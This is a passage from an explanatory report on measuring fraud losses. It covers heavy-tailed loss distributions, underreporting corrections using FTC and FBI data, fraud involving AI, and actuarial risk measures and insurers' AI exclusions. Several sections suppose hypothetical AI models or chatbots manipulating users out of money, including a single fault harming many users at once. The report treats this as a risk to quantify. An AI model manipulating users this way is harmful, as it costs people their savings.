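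The limit differs from person to person, and wealth itself has a heavy tail. If nobody can lose more than they own, the share of people who lose more than $1 million can't be higher than the share who have more than $1 million. The tail of individual losses therefore can't be heavier than the tail of wealth, for which Florêncio and Herley give an index of 1.32. The estimate of about 1.5 for older people's losses above $100,000 is consistent with that. Borrowing and access to other people's money loosen the limit somewhat. An infinite mean is still implausible for individual losses, although their tail can be heavy enough to make averages from ordinary surveys unreliable.

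Companies can lose far more, and published estimates of the tail index for their losses are lower. Studies that Chen and Wang review put the index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. For banks' operational losses, which include fraud and failed internal processes, estimates for eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly.

Fraud by company managers also seems to have a heavy tail. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, explain this with a model in which a manager doesn't know how good the company's monitor is at detecting fraud. Each time the manager gets away with a fraud, he thinks the monitor is weaker than he had thought before, and commits a larger one. Chen and Wang report a tail index of 0.65 from this work, whereas *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) gives an index of 1 for what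 appears to be the same study. Either figure would imply an infinite mean. A scam against an individual could also grow if the scammer asked for more after each payment, but the victim's savings would run out much sooner.

Researchers disagree about whether cyber losses have a finite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) analysed losses from 2008 to 2020 and found tail indices below 1 across business sectors, which implies an infinite mean. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) used a database of more than 200,000 complaints to the Gendarmerie nationale, a French police force. They found a heavy tail but a finite mean, which they consider necessary for insurance.

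The choice of victims may explain much of this disagreement. The French complaints came from individuals and companies in mainly rural and suburban areas, and the companies were mostly small or medium-sized. The most they could lose would be less than a multinational could. More data may not settle whether losses come from a distribution with an infinite mean, because a finite set of losses always has a finite average. As *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* acknowledges, no one can be sure that any real dataset comes from such a distribution. Analysts can avoid the problem by cutting off the tail at some maximum or making it thinner beyond a certain point, but the expected loss then depends partly on the point they choose.

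The limit on individual losses also doesn't apply when a researcher measures losses per incident instead of per victim. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found a tail index of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of personal identities lost in each data breach. The largest possible breach grew faster than the size of the organisation, so an organisation ten times as large could lose about 20 times as many identities. With an index that low, the running total also grows faster than time, so doubling the observation period would multiply the total's expected scale by about 2.7, even if breaches were no more frequent. These figures count identities, and financial losses could follow a different pattern.

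The equivalent of a breach for an AI model would be a single fault that led it to manipulate many users in the same way. Each user's savings would limit their loss, but the total loss from the incident could keep growing with the number of users. Losses per user could therefore have a finite mean that a large enough study might estimate, but losses per incident might have no finite mean.

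## How does unreported fraud change each measure?

Complaint databases record only what victims choose to report. To estimate the rest, researchers divide the reported figure by a reporting rate, the share of victims, or of losses, that reaches an official database:

actual figure = reported figure ÷ reporting rate

If 5% of victims report, each report represents 20 victims. If everyone reported at the same rate, correcting for underreporting would raise every figure by the same factor and leave comparisons between frauds unchanged. But people who lose $50 are unlikely to report at the same rate as people who lose their retirement savings, and uneven reporting affects frequency, expected loss and tail loss in different ways.

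### How often do victims report?

Surveys can measure unreported fraud by asking victims whether they complained. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, victims complained to someone other than family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer. Only 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. That rate was around 20% for debt-relief fraud and less than 1% for fraudulent weight-loss products. If the two frauds had equal numbers of victims, an official database would contain at least roughly 20 times as many complaints about debt relief as about weight-loss products.

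The 4.8% reporting rate mostly describes small losses, since three-quarters of victims in the 2017 survey lost $250 or less. The rate may also be too high, because people who hide a fraud from an interviewer probably hide it from the authorities as well. A loose definition of fraud would make the rate too low, because it would count people who were merely disappointed by a diet product and had little reason to complain to the government.

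Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, used company records instead of victims' memories. For nine law enforcement cases, Raval had a database of the people affected and the complaints about the company in Consumer Sentinel. Dividing complaints by victims gives a reporting rate for each case:

| Case | Victims | Complaints | Reporting rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
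| Case B (industry undisclosed) | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.035% | $40–$90 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.07% | $30–$40 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | 650 | 0.10% | $90 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,493 | 1,062 | 0.35% | $60 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 69,576 | 510 | 0.73% | $110 |
| PHLG (money transfers in imposter scams) | 2,641 | 289 | 10.9% | $500 |
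| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,361 | 322 | 2.8% | $2,200 |
| Guidance (business coaching) | 6,696 | 193 | 2.9% | $1,600–$8,000 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | 259 | 14.4% | $2,800 |

The FTC summarises these results as a reporting rate of 2.0% in cases where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. Both averages give each case equal weight, and the 2.0% comes mostly from PHLG. About 90% of the complaints in that case went to Western Union or MoneyGram, the companies that had transferred the money, rather than to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Without PHLG, the average for small losses is 0.26%. Pooling the victims instead of averaging the cases gives 0.05% for small losses and 3.9% for larger ones.

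The choice of cases probably pushes the rates up, because Raval needed at least 150 complaints per company for the statistical analysis, which excluded frauds that hardly anyone reported. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and none was a romance or cryptocurrency investment scam.

Reporting also varies between communities. Raval estimated that the ratio of complaints to victims falls by 61% as the share of black residents in an area rises from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for Hispanic residents, after controlling for income, education and other factors. In the 2015 data, heavily black areas had a slightly higher complaint rate than areas with few black residents, but more than three times the estimated victimisation rate. Comparing complaints about two AI models could be misleading in the same way if one model's users were less inclined to complain.

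The reporting rate also changes over time. Grosz and Raval (2025) found in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* that complaints to the FTC rose by 28% when the agency made its complaint website easier to use, mainly because more people finished the form. Raval's nine cases predate the new website, so their reporting rates may be somewhat too low for recent complaints.

### From $13 billion to $31 billion or $196 billion

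The FTC used Raval's rates to estimate the total cost of fraud in 2024. It made two estimates, which differ only in the reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more:

| Size of loss | Reported | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (6.7%) |
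| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion (100%) | $176 billion (6.7%) |
| Total | $12.7 billion | $31.3 billion | $196 billion |

The whole difference of about $165 billion comes from the bottom band, where neither Anderson nor Raval has data. If r is the reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more, the total in billions of dollars is:

total = 19.5 + 11.8 ÷ r

The estimated loss depends heavily on the assumed reporting rate. A rate of 50% gives $43 billion, 20% gives $79 billion and 10% gives $138 billion. A rate of 3% would give more than $400 billion, so the upper estimate isn't a maximum. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, an account of an FTC official's testimony to Congress, mentions that the cost may have been as high as $195.9 billion but gives no lower figure.

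The FTC calls its lower estimate very conservative, and complaints to the FBI support that description. In 2025 the FTC counted 6,769 reports of losses of $100,000 or more from people aged 60 and over, excluding complaints made to the FBI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 12,444 people in the same age group who lost more than $100,000. Even if everyone in the FTC's count had also complained to the FBI, more than 5,600 people with very large losses would be missing from the FTC's count. Full reporting therefore looks very unlikely, though the comparison is imperfect because the FBI's figure covers some crimes other than fraud and the FTC's estimate of total losses does include some FBI complaints.

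It is harder to say whether 6.7% is too low. People who lose a lot have more reason to find out where to complain, and in Raval's cases the reporting rate was generally higher when losses were larger. But people with large losses may also be more ashamed, and some don't yet know they have lost anything. In cryptocurrency investment scams, victims see fake profits for as long as they keep paying in. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes an FBI operation that sought out people while the fraud was still going on and has notified more than 8,000 victims of such scams.

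Matching names across the two databases could narrow the range. The share of the FBI's large-loss victims who also appear in Consumer Sentinel would estimate how often such people report to Sentinel. If 2,000 of the 12,444 appeared in both, the rate would be about 16%. The estimate would probably be too high, because someone who complains to one agency is more likely to complain to another, but it would at least come from people with large losses.

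The FTC estimated that people aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, and between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. The growth rate is also uncertain, because the lower estimate rose by 32% and the upper one by 47%. Novak (2026) gives the 47% figure in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*. Missing ages add to the uncertainty. According to Rijo, only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included the person's age. For its 2024 estimate, the FTC assumed that, among people who lost similar amounts, those who left out their age were as likely to be 60 or over as those who gave it.

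The United States has no government-wide estimate to compare these figures with, and no common definition of a scam. In 2025 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended that federal agencies agree on a definition and produce a single estimate of the number of people affected. The FBI and FTC raised concerns, including that agencies have different authorities and mandates.

### Counts depend on small losses, totals on large ones

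The same reporting rates give a much narrower range for the number of victims. In 2024 the FTC received 109,580 loss reports from people aged 60 and over. The median loss was $900, so about 55,000 reports were for roughly $1,000 or less. Another 30,000 were for $1,000 to $10,000, and 24,804 were for $10,000 or more. Dividing the 55,000 by a reporting rate of 2.0% gives 2.7 million victims, and dividing the 30,000 by a rate of 6.7% gives about 450,000. People with large losses add 25,000 if they all reported and 370,000 if only 6.7% did. The total is 3.2 million in the first case and 3.6 million in the second, a difference of about a tenth.

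A simpler method is to apply one multiplier to every loss. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the true cost in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times the losses reported to the FBI. It multiplies cryptocurrency losses by about the same factor, from $11.4 billion to $80.7 billion. This is equivalent to assuming that 14% of all losses reach the FBI, whatever their size. Applied to the FTC's 2024 reports, the multiplier would give a total of about $90 billion. The FTC's method would give the same total if victims reported about one in six losses of $10,000 or more, so the figure is plausible. The number of victims is a different matter, as estimates for older people in 2024 show:

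| | As reported | All large losses reported | 6.7% of large losses reported | Everything multiplied by 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 110,000 | 3.2 million | 3.6 million | 780,000 |
| Total loss | $2.4 billion | $4.5 billion | $36 billion | $17 billion |
| Average loss per victim | $22,000 | $1,400 | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| Victims who lost over $100,000 | 5,125 | 5,125 | 76,000 | 36,000 |

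A large loss here means $10,000 or more. The totals are lower than the FTC's range for older people because they leave out reports with no age and complaints to the FBI. They are also based on the assumption that older people's losses fall into the three size bands in the same proportions as in the FTC's estimate.

With the FTC's rates, the number of victims rises about thirtyfold regardless of the assumption about large losses. Total loss and expected loss per person differ by a factor of eight between the two assumptions, and the number of people who lost over $100,000 differs by a factor of 15. The average loss per victim falls in both cases because most victims who didn't report lost little. The single multiplier can't show these effects because it raises frequency and total loss equally, leaves severity unchanged and preserves every ranking in the original complaints, including any that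 are wrong.

Counting unreported small losses also lowers a tail measure based on a percentage of victims, even though no individual loss changes. Among the older people who reported a loss, the worst-hit 1% lost an average of at least $318,000 each. If all large losses were already in the database, the worst-hit 1% of the corrected total of victims would be 32,000 people, more than the number who lost $10,000 or more. Their average loss would be about $73,000.

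The narrow range for the number of victims depends on the 2.0% reporting rate for small losses, which is weakly supported. Using 0.26%, the average without PHLG, would raise the number of victims six- or sevenfold, to about 22 million. At that rate, total loss would roughly double if all large losses were reported, but rise by only about 14% if 6.7% of them were. The pooled rate of 0.05% would imply more than 100 million small frauds a year against older people, or more than one for every American aged 60 or over. That is hard to believe, so the pooled rate probably reflects one enormous case more than small frauds in general.

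Unequal reporting could also change the ranking of the three imaginary models, A, B and C. Model A took $50 from each of 2,000 people, B took $1,000 from each of 200, and C took $150,000 from one. At Raval's rates, a complaint database would contain about 40 complaints about A, totaling $2,000, and about 13 about B, totaling $13,000. There is a 93% chance that it would contain none about C. If everyone with a large loss reported it, C would appear to have done more than ten times as much damage as B, although B's true total is higher.

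Dividing by the reporting rate would roughly recover the true figures for A and B. The true loss for C was $150,000, but the corrected figure would be zero if the victim didn't report it and $2.2 million if they did. The method is right on average over many such models, but its estimate for a single model with one victim will be far off.

### Silence and exaggeration

Complaint totals leave out fraud that victims don't report, which lowers them. Exaggeration usually raises survey totals, because there is no upper limit on how much a respondent can overstate a loss. The true figure can still be higher than both totals, because a survey that happens to miss the largest losses will also be too low.

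Scaling up reported losses to account for unreported fraud also scales up any exaggeration in the reports. If someone who lost $50,000 tells the FTC they lost $100,000, the reported total is $50,000 too high. Dividing that total by a reporting rate of 6.7% makes the estimate about $750,000 too high.

False answers in a survey can distort the reporting rate too. Suppose half of the people Anderson counted as victims had not been defrauded, and none of that half had complained to an authority. The true reporting rate would then be 9.6% instead of 4.8%, and anyone who used the lower rate to correct a complaint total would get an estimate twice as high as it should be.

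### Which frauds involve AI?

Estimates of fraud involving AI have a second gap. A victim has to report the fraud and also has to know, and mention, that the scammer used AI:

recorded AI losses = actual AI losses × reporting rate × attribution rate

The attribution rate is the share of reported AI losses for which the complaint mentions AI. In 2025 the FBI logged 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These were 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints.

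This doesn't mean that AI doubles the loss from a scam, because investment scams, which are unusually costly, made up 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of complaints overall. The average loss to investment scams was about $145,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $118,000 across all complaints. For romance and similar confidence scams, the average was lower with AI, at about $30,000 against $40,000. The victims' ages also matter. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, people aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI complaints but suffered $352 million of the losses, which is 39% of the total.

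Complaints probably mention AI more often when its use is easier to notice. About 6% of investment scam complaints mentioned it, compared with 0.4% of complaints about phishing and related tricks, although the FBI notes that chatbots can quickly write official-sounding emails. A victim may later recognise a celebrity video as a fake, but an email written by a chatbot can look like any other email. The complaints therefore probably undercount AI-written text, which is the main output of the language models that companies test for persuasiveness. Banks and police may also investigate large losses more closely, which would make them more likely to discover any use of AI. That could partly explain why complaints mentioning AI made up 2.2% of complaints but 4.3% of losses.

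The FBI reports that investment scams mentioning AI cost $632 million, while all investment scams cost more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is likely, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the scammers in many of the other cases may not have used AI. Some complaints could also mention AI when the scammer only pretended to have it, as with a fake AI trading program.

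The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure. This estimate adjusts for victims who didn't report the fraud, but not for those who reported it without mentioning AI. If half of the victims who reported AI fraud mentioned AI, the estimate would be $12.6 billion, and if one in ten did, it would be $63 billion. We can't tell from the complaints alone which figure is closer to the truth.

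Even perfect attribution would not measure uplift, the extra harm that a model makes possible compared with a stated baseline without it. Criminals ran investment scams long before chatbots existed, and they would have taken some of the $893 million without AI. If AI mainly lets scammers contact more people, its uplift would increase the frequency of fraud without changing the average loss. Complaints are even less useful for comparing models, because a victim who can't tell whether a scammer used AI can't tell which model it was. And if a chatbot persuades someone to make a ruinous decision with no criminal involved, the person may have no fraud to report.

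## How do insurers combine frequency and severity?

Insurers, like evaluators of AI models, have to reduce a long list of possible losses to a few numbers. They set a price for each policy, starting from expected loss. They also hold money, called capital, in case of a bad year, and how much they need depends on the tail.

### The collective risk model

The standard way to combine frequency and severity is the collective risk model, which treats the total loss in a period as the sum of a random number of random losses. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook by a group of actuaries, writes it as:

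total loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of losses and each X is the size of one loss. If the sizes all follow the same distribution and don't depend on each other or on N, then:

mean of total = E[N] × E[X]

variance of total = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]²

E is the mean and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The mean is frequency times severity for the whole group. The first term of the variance comes from uncertainty about the size of each loss, and the second from uncertainty about the number of losses.

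Suppose the figures for the imaginary models A, B and C are long-run averages over many batches of 100,000 conversations. Suppose also that the number of victims per batch follows a Poisson distribution, the usual starting point for counting independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. Total losses per batch would then average $100,000 for A, $200,000 for B and $150,000 for C, with standard deviations of about $2,200, $14,000 and $150,000. C would cause no losses in 37% of batches. In another 26%, it would have two or more victims and cause larger losses than B. In a single test of this size, C could therefore appear to be the most or least harmful model, although B has the highest expected loss.

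When losses vary a lot in size, that variation usually causes most of the uncertainty in the total. For example, a group might average 200 victims a year, with losses that follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and a tail index of 1.2, capped at $1 million. Its total losses would average about $950,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about $350,000. About 96% of the variance comes from the sizes of the losses, so an insurer who knew in advance exactly how many people would be defrauded would reduce the standard deviation by only 2%.

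The model's assumptions can fail if, for example, a chatbot becomes more persuasive, because it might then find more victims and also take more from each of them. Suppose that 100 people lose $1,000 each in one year and 300 people lose $3,000 each in the next. Multiplying the average number of victims, 200, by the average of the two years' losses per victim, $2,000, gives $400,000. The actual average yearly loss is $500,000, because the larger losses came in the year with more victims.

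### Why insurers model the two parts separately

Most insurers model frequency and severity separately, rather than fitting one distribution to total losses, because different things affect them. *Loss Data Analytics* gives the example of home insurance, where a visible security system affects how often burglars break in, while building costs affect how much repairs cost. Looser standards for accepting customers may raise only the number of claims, while inflation raises only their size. The records are often separate too, with one file listing every policyholder, including those who never claim, and another listing the claims and their amounts.

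The same argument applies to AI models. A new version of a chatbot might manipulate people more often without changing how much each person could lose. If the company then connected it to users' bank accounts, severity could rise while the rate of manipulation stayed the same. An evaluator who tracked only total losses would see them rise both times, but would not know whether to retrain the model or restrict its access.

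Separate modelling also helps when there are few losses to learn from. Insurers use a method called credibility, which blends a customer's own record with the average for similar customers:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group average

Z is between 0 and 1, and rises as the insurer collects more years of data on the customer. The textbook gives the example of a group of 2,000 policyholders who average 0.17 claims a year. Someone with three claims in five years has a personal rate of 0.6, but Z is only 0.24, so the insurer should expect about 0.28 claims a year from that person. Most of the difference between the person's rate and the group's is probably luck. A new AI model with a handful of recorded harms presents a similar problem, although it is less clear which older models to compare it with.

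### Deductibles, limits and layers

Insurers rarely cover the whole of a loss. A deductible is the amount the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and a limit is the most the insurer will pay. Together they cut each loss into layers. The insurer's average cost for a layer is the area under the curve P(loss > x) between its lower and upper edges. For Pareto losses with a minimum of $1,000, the average loss divides up as follows:

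| Part of each loss | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | $2,370 | $2,850 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | $430 | $1,160 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | $140 | $730 |
| Above $1 million | $60 | $1,260 |
| Mean loss | $3,000 | $6,000 |

The bottom layer costs only 20% more in the second case, but the top layer costs about 20 times as much. An insurer with a $10,000 limit could be badly wrong about the tail index and still charge nearly the right price, because its losses would depend mainly on the number of victims. An insurer that covered only losses above $1 million would need to know the tail index very precisely.

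Deductibles have the opposite effect, because they remove small losses. With a tail index of 1.5, a $5,000 deductible eliminates payment on 91% of losses and cuts the insurer's cost by 70%. With an index of 1.2, it eliminates payment on 86% of losses but cuts the cost by only 40%. Customers have little reason to report a loss smaller than the deductible, so the insurer's records show fewer losses, and larger ones on average, than customers suffer. Complaint databases have a similar bias but no known cutoff.

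A policy limit caps the insurer's payment but doesn't reduce the harm. If someone loses $400,000 and the insurer pays $100,000, the other $300,000 is still lost. An insurer's claims record can therefore understate the worst losses, even when it includes every claim.

### Value at risk and tail value at risk

Insurers need a measure of bad outcomes to decide how much capital to hold. One measure, value at risk, is the loss they expect to exceed only with a stated probability. If the 99% value at risk is $1 million, there is a 1% chance of losing more than that. Tail value at risk, also called expected shortfall or tail loss, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

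For Pareto losses, with m the minimum loss, a the tail index and q the confidence level, such as 0.99:

value at risk = m × (1 − q)^(−1/a)

tail value at risk = value at risk × a ÷ (a − 1)

With a $1,000 minimum loss and a tail index of 1.5, the 99% value at risk is about $21,500 and the tail value at risk is about $64,600. Lowering the index to 1.2 roughly doubles the value at risk, to about $46,400, and more than quadruples the tail value at risk, to about $278,500.

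The 99% value at risk is the least an insurer could lose in the worst 1% of cases, though people often describe it as the most. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, call it a "best of worst cases scenario". *Loss Data Analytics* compares a loss that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 with an exponentially distributed loss, which has no upper limit. Both have a 95% value at risk of 95, but their tail values at risk, which are the average losses in the worst 5% of cases, are 97.5 and about 127.

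Value at risk can miss a disaster that is rarer than the cutoff. In the example of the three AI models, the 99% value at risk per conversation is $50 for model A and zero for both B and C. C's $150,000 loss appears only when the cutoff is rarer than one conversation in 100,000. Tail value at risk ranks C worst once the tail is smaller than 150 conversations in 100,000.

According to Milliman's *How equivalent are the quantitative aspects of Swiss Solvency Test*, the European Union's rules for insurers, Solvency II, use value at risk at 99.5%, while Switzerland uses tail value at risk at 99%. For a bell curve centred on zero, the two standards differ by about 3%. For a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.2, the Swiss measure is more than three times as high. The choice of measure therefore matters much more when extreme losses are more likely. These single-loss comparisons are only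 illustrations, because both sets of rules apply to the change in an insurer's whole financial position over a year.

Value at risk has the practical advantage of being easy to check against experience, because losses should exceed a 99% value at risk about once in every 100 periods. Checking a tail average, such as expected shortfall, requires enough extreme losses to average. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, give this difficulty as a reason why banks had not widely adopted expected shortfall. International banking rules have since adopted it despite the difficulty.

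### When does combining risks make them safer?

Insurance works by pooling. One house may burn down, but the share of 100,000 houses that burn down each year is fairly steady. A good measure of risk should usually reflect this. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that such a measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent:

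- If one risk always costs at least as much as another, its measure is at least as high.
- Doubling every loss doubles the measure.
- Adding a certain loss of $100 adds $100 to the measure.
- The measure for two risks together is no higher than the sum of their separate measures.

Expected loss and tail value at risk have all four properties. Value at risk lacks the last one. Frequency lacks the second and third, since doubling every loss leaves the number of victims unchanged. The standard deviation lacks the first. A certain loss of $4 has a standard deviation of zero, while a 75% chance of losing $4 has a standard deviation of $1.73, even though it can never turn out worse than the certain loss. Coherence is therefore a reason not to use frequency alone, but it isn't a reason to prefer either expected loss or tail value at risk over the other.

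Acerbi and colleagues show how value at risk can make pooled risks look more dangerous than separate ones. Each of two bonds normally repays 100, but has a 3% chance of repaying 70 and a 2% chance of repaying 90. They never fail at the same time. At the 95% level, measured from expected repayment, value at risk is 8.9 for each bond but 27.8 for the pair, more than the sum of 17.8. Expected shortfall is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, less than the sum of 41.8, so it reflects the benefit of holding both. Value at risk makes the pair look more dangerous than its parts only because it understates the danger of each bond alone.

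Something similar could happen if a company assessed a chatbot one feature at a time. Suppose two features each have an independent 0.6% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and otherwise do no harm. Each feature has a 99% value at risk of zero, so separate assessments using this measure would not reveal the danger. Together, the features have about a 1.2% chance of causing at least one disaster, so the 99% value at risk for the whole product is the full loss from one disaster.

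Daníelsson and colleagues argue that such failures are rare in finance. They prove that, far enough into the tail, the value at risk of pooled losses is less than the sum of the separate values whenever the tail index is above 1, even if the risks are related, provided that they don't move in exact proportion. By their approximation, the pooled value for two independent Pareto losses is about 79% of that sum when the index is 1.5, and 89% when it is 1.2. But they make exceptions for losses that are almost always small and occasionally enormous, such as when a government suddenly devalues a currency it had held steady. Severe manipulation by a model that is usually harmless could well follow that pattern.

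The other exception is a tail index of 1 or less, where the mean is infinite. With an index of 0.7, the same approximation puts the combined value at risk 35% above the sum. Chen and Embrechts (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove the stronger result that a weighted average of several independent Pareto losses with infinite means is more likely than one of them alone to exceed any given level. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should then refuse to pool. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* advises holding only one such risk, and finds signs that pooling also increases risk among six types of bank loss with different tail indices. Individual fraud losses probably have an index above 1, so pooling them should reduce risk, as long as they are not too closely related.

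### What happens when losses share a cause?

Losses share a cause when one event affects many people at once. A hurricane does this to houses, and a fault in a widely used AI model could do it to users. Statisticians measure the connection with a correlation, which is 0 when two people's losses are unrelated and 1 when they move exactly together. If n people each have losses with standard deviation s, and every pair has a correlation of r, then:

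standard deviation of total = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Even a very small correlation matters when n is large. With 10,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is about ten times what it would be if the losses were independent, and with a million people it is about 100 times. The standard deviation of the average loss can't fall below s × √r, however many people are added.

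This example shows what a correlation of 0.01 could look like. In each case, 10,000 people use a model for a year, 2% are harmed on average, and every victim loses $1,000. The losses are independent in the first case, while in the others the model has an occasional bad year in which it harms far more people.

| | Independent losses | Bad year 1 time in 10 | Bad year 1 time in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
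| People harmed in a normal year | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| People harmed in a bad year | – | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| Average total loss | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Standard deviation of total | $14,000 | $141,000 | $141,000 |
| 99% value at risk of total | $233,000 | $651,000 | $225,000 |
| 99% tail value at risk of total | $237,000 | $662,000 | $1.2 million |

Frequency, severity and expected loss are the same in all three cases. Tail loss per person is also the same, since the worst-hit 1% of people always lose $1,000 each. Only measures of the total loss reflect the shared cause, and some reflect it better than others. When the bad year comes once in 200 years, tail value at risk is five times as high as for independent losses, but value at risk is slightly lower, because the bad year lies beyond the 1% cutoff and normal years are a little better.

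Actuaries can include shared causes in the collective risk model by letting the number of losses vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. In the example, the variance of the number of victims is 196 if losses are independent and about 19,800 with the correlation. Actuaries often model such counts with the negative binomial distribution, which has a variance larger than its mean. It would suit a risk that varies gradually from year to year better than one with a rare, distinct fault.

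Another approach, which Daníelsson and colleagues use for investments, splits each loss into a shared part and a personal part:

loss to person i = bᵢ × R + Qᵢ

R is the shared factor, bᵢ is how exposed person i is to it, and Qᵢ is everything specific to that person. Pooling averages out the Q terms but leaves R. For a chatbot, R might represent how manipulative the current version is, and bᵢ how much user i relies on it.

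One model talking to millions of people is a much stronger shared cause than anything in ordinary fraud, because an update to the model can change every conversation at once, whereas thousands of separate scammers don't all change their methods on the same day. The company can also fix a fault for everyone together, which may shorten the bad period if it notices in time. The correlation of 0.01 is only an assumption. Estimating the real figure would require data from several versions of a model or several periods, because one test of one version measures a single value of R, however many people take part.

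### How do insurers treat fraud and AI?

When insurers can't estimate a tail well, they usually limit their exposure to it. The form of manipulation that businesses most often insure against is social-engineering fraud, in which a criminal tricks an employee into sending money. Traditional crime policies focus on theft, and insurers have disputed claims by arguing that the employee paid willingly. Many insurers now cover this fraud as an addition to a crime or cyber policy, usually with a sublimit, which is a cap lower than the policy's main limit. For example, a policy with a $5 million limit might pay no more than $250,000 for such fraud.

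A sublimit keeps the insurer's average payment finite whatever the tail index. This is useful for cover sold to companies, whose cyber losses may have an index below 1. The insurer then mainly needs to know how often the fraud happens, and the victim bears any loss above the sublimit.

The main change in AI liability insurance in 2026 has been the spread of exclusions, which remove a risk from a policy altogether. Verisk, a company whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, Verisk's definition covers any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses. That would include every chatbot. One of the forms excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising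 injury, which includes libel. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use these forms. An Australian trade report, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, likewise reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to applying them.

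By August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the United States, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. This count does not show what share of policies have an exclusion. Rosanes also reports that no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, describes exclusions spreading through both general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

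The second type matters more for manipulation. General liability insurance mostly covers injury and property damage, so even without an exclusion it would often not pay for savings lost through a chatbot's bad advice. Errors-and-omissions insurance comes closer to covering that kind of loss. Both policies protect the business that used the AI, and the person harmed would normally have to make a claim against that business first.

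Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market has no clear standard and that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI. Munich Re, a reinsurer, has offered cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a specialist company, began selling AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025.

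Exclusions are weak evidence that AI causes large losses, because insurers also exclude risks that they have too little data to price or that could produce thousands of claims at once. Widespread exclusions would, however, make harm from AI harder to measure, because insurers wouldn't collect records of harm they didn't pay for. The data that would make the risk easier to price would then accumulate more slowly.

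### Expected loss or tail loss?

The best argument for expected loss is that the combined figure for two models is the sum of their separate expected losses, whether or not the losses share a cause. An evaluator can also subtract the expected loss from the expected benefit. Adding two models' tail losses, by contrast, gives only an upper limit on their combined tail loss, and finding the actual figure requires knowing how often their worst cases coincide.

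But expected loss doesn't measure how losses are spread. An insurer that charged only the expected loss would eventually go bankrupt, even if its estimates were right on average, because a bad enough run of years would exhaust its capital. Insurers therefore add a margin for risk. One formula in *Loss Data Analytics* adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With a multiple of one half, the total price for the 10,000 people above would be $207,000 if their losses were independent and about $270,000 if each pair of losses had a correlation of 0.01.

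An insurer can offset one customer's large loss with premiums from thousands of others, but an uninsured person who loses their retirement savings isn't helped by most users losing nothing. Tail loss gives weight to that person's loss. However, it ignores every loss outside the tail, so a model could start taking $50 from far more people without changing its tail loss. This is why insurers use expected loss to set prices and tail loss to set capital.

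The main practical objection to tail loss is its sensitivity to the fitted tail. These figures are for Pareto losses with a $1,000 minimum:

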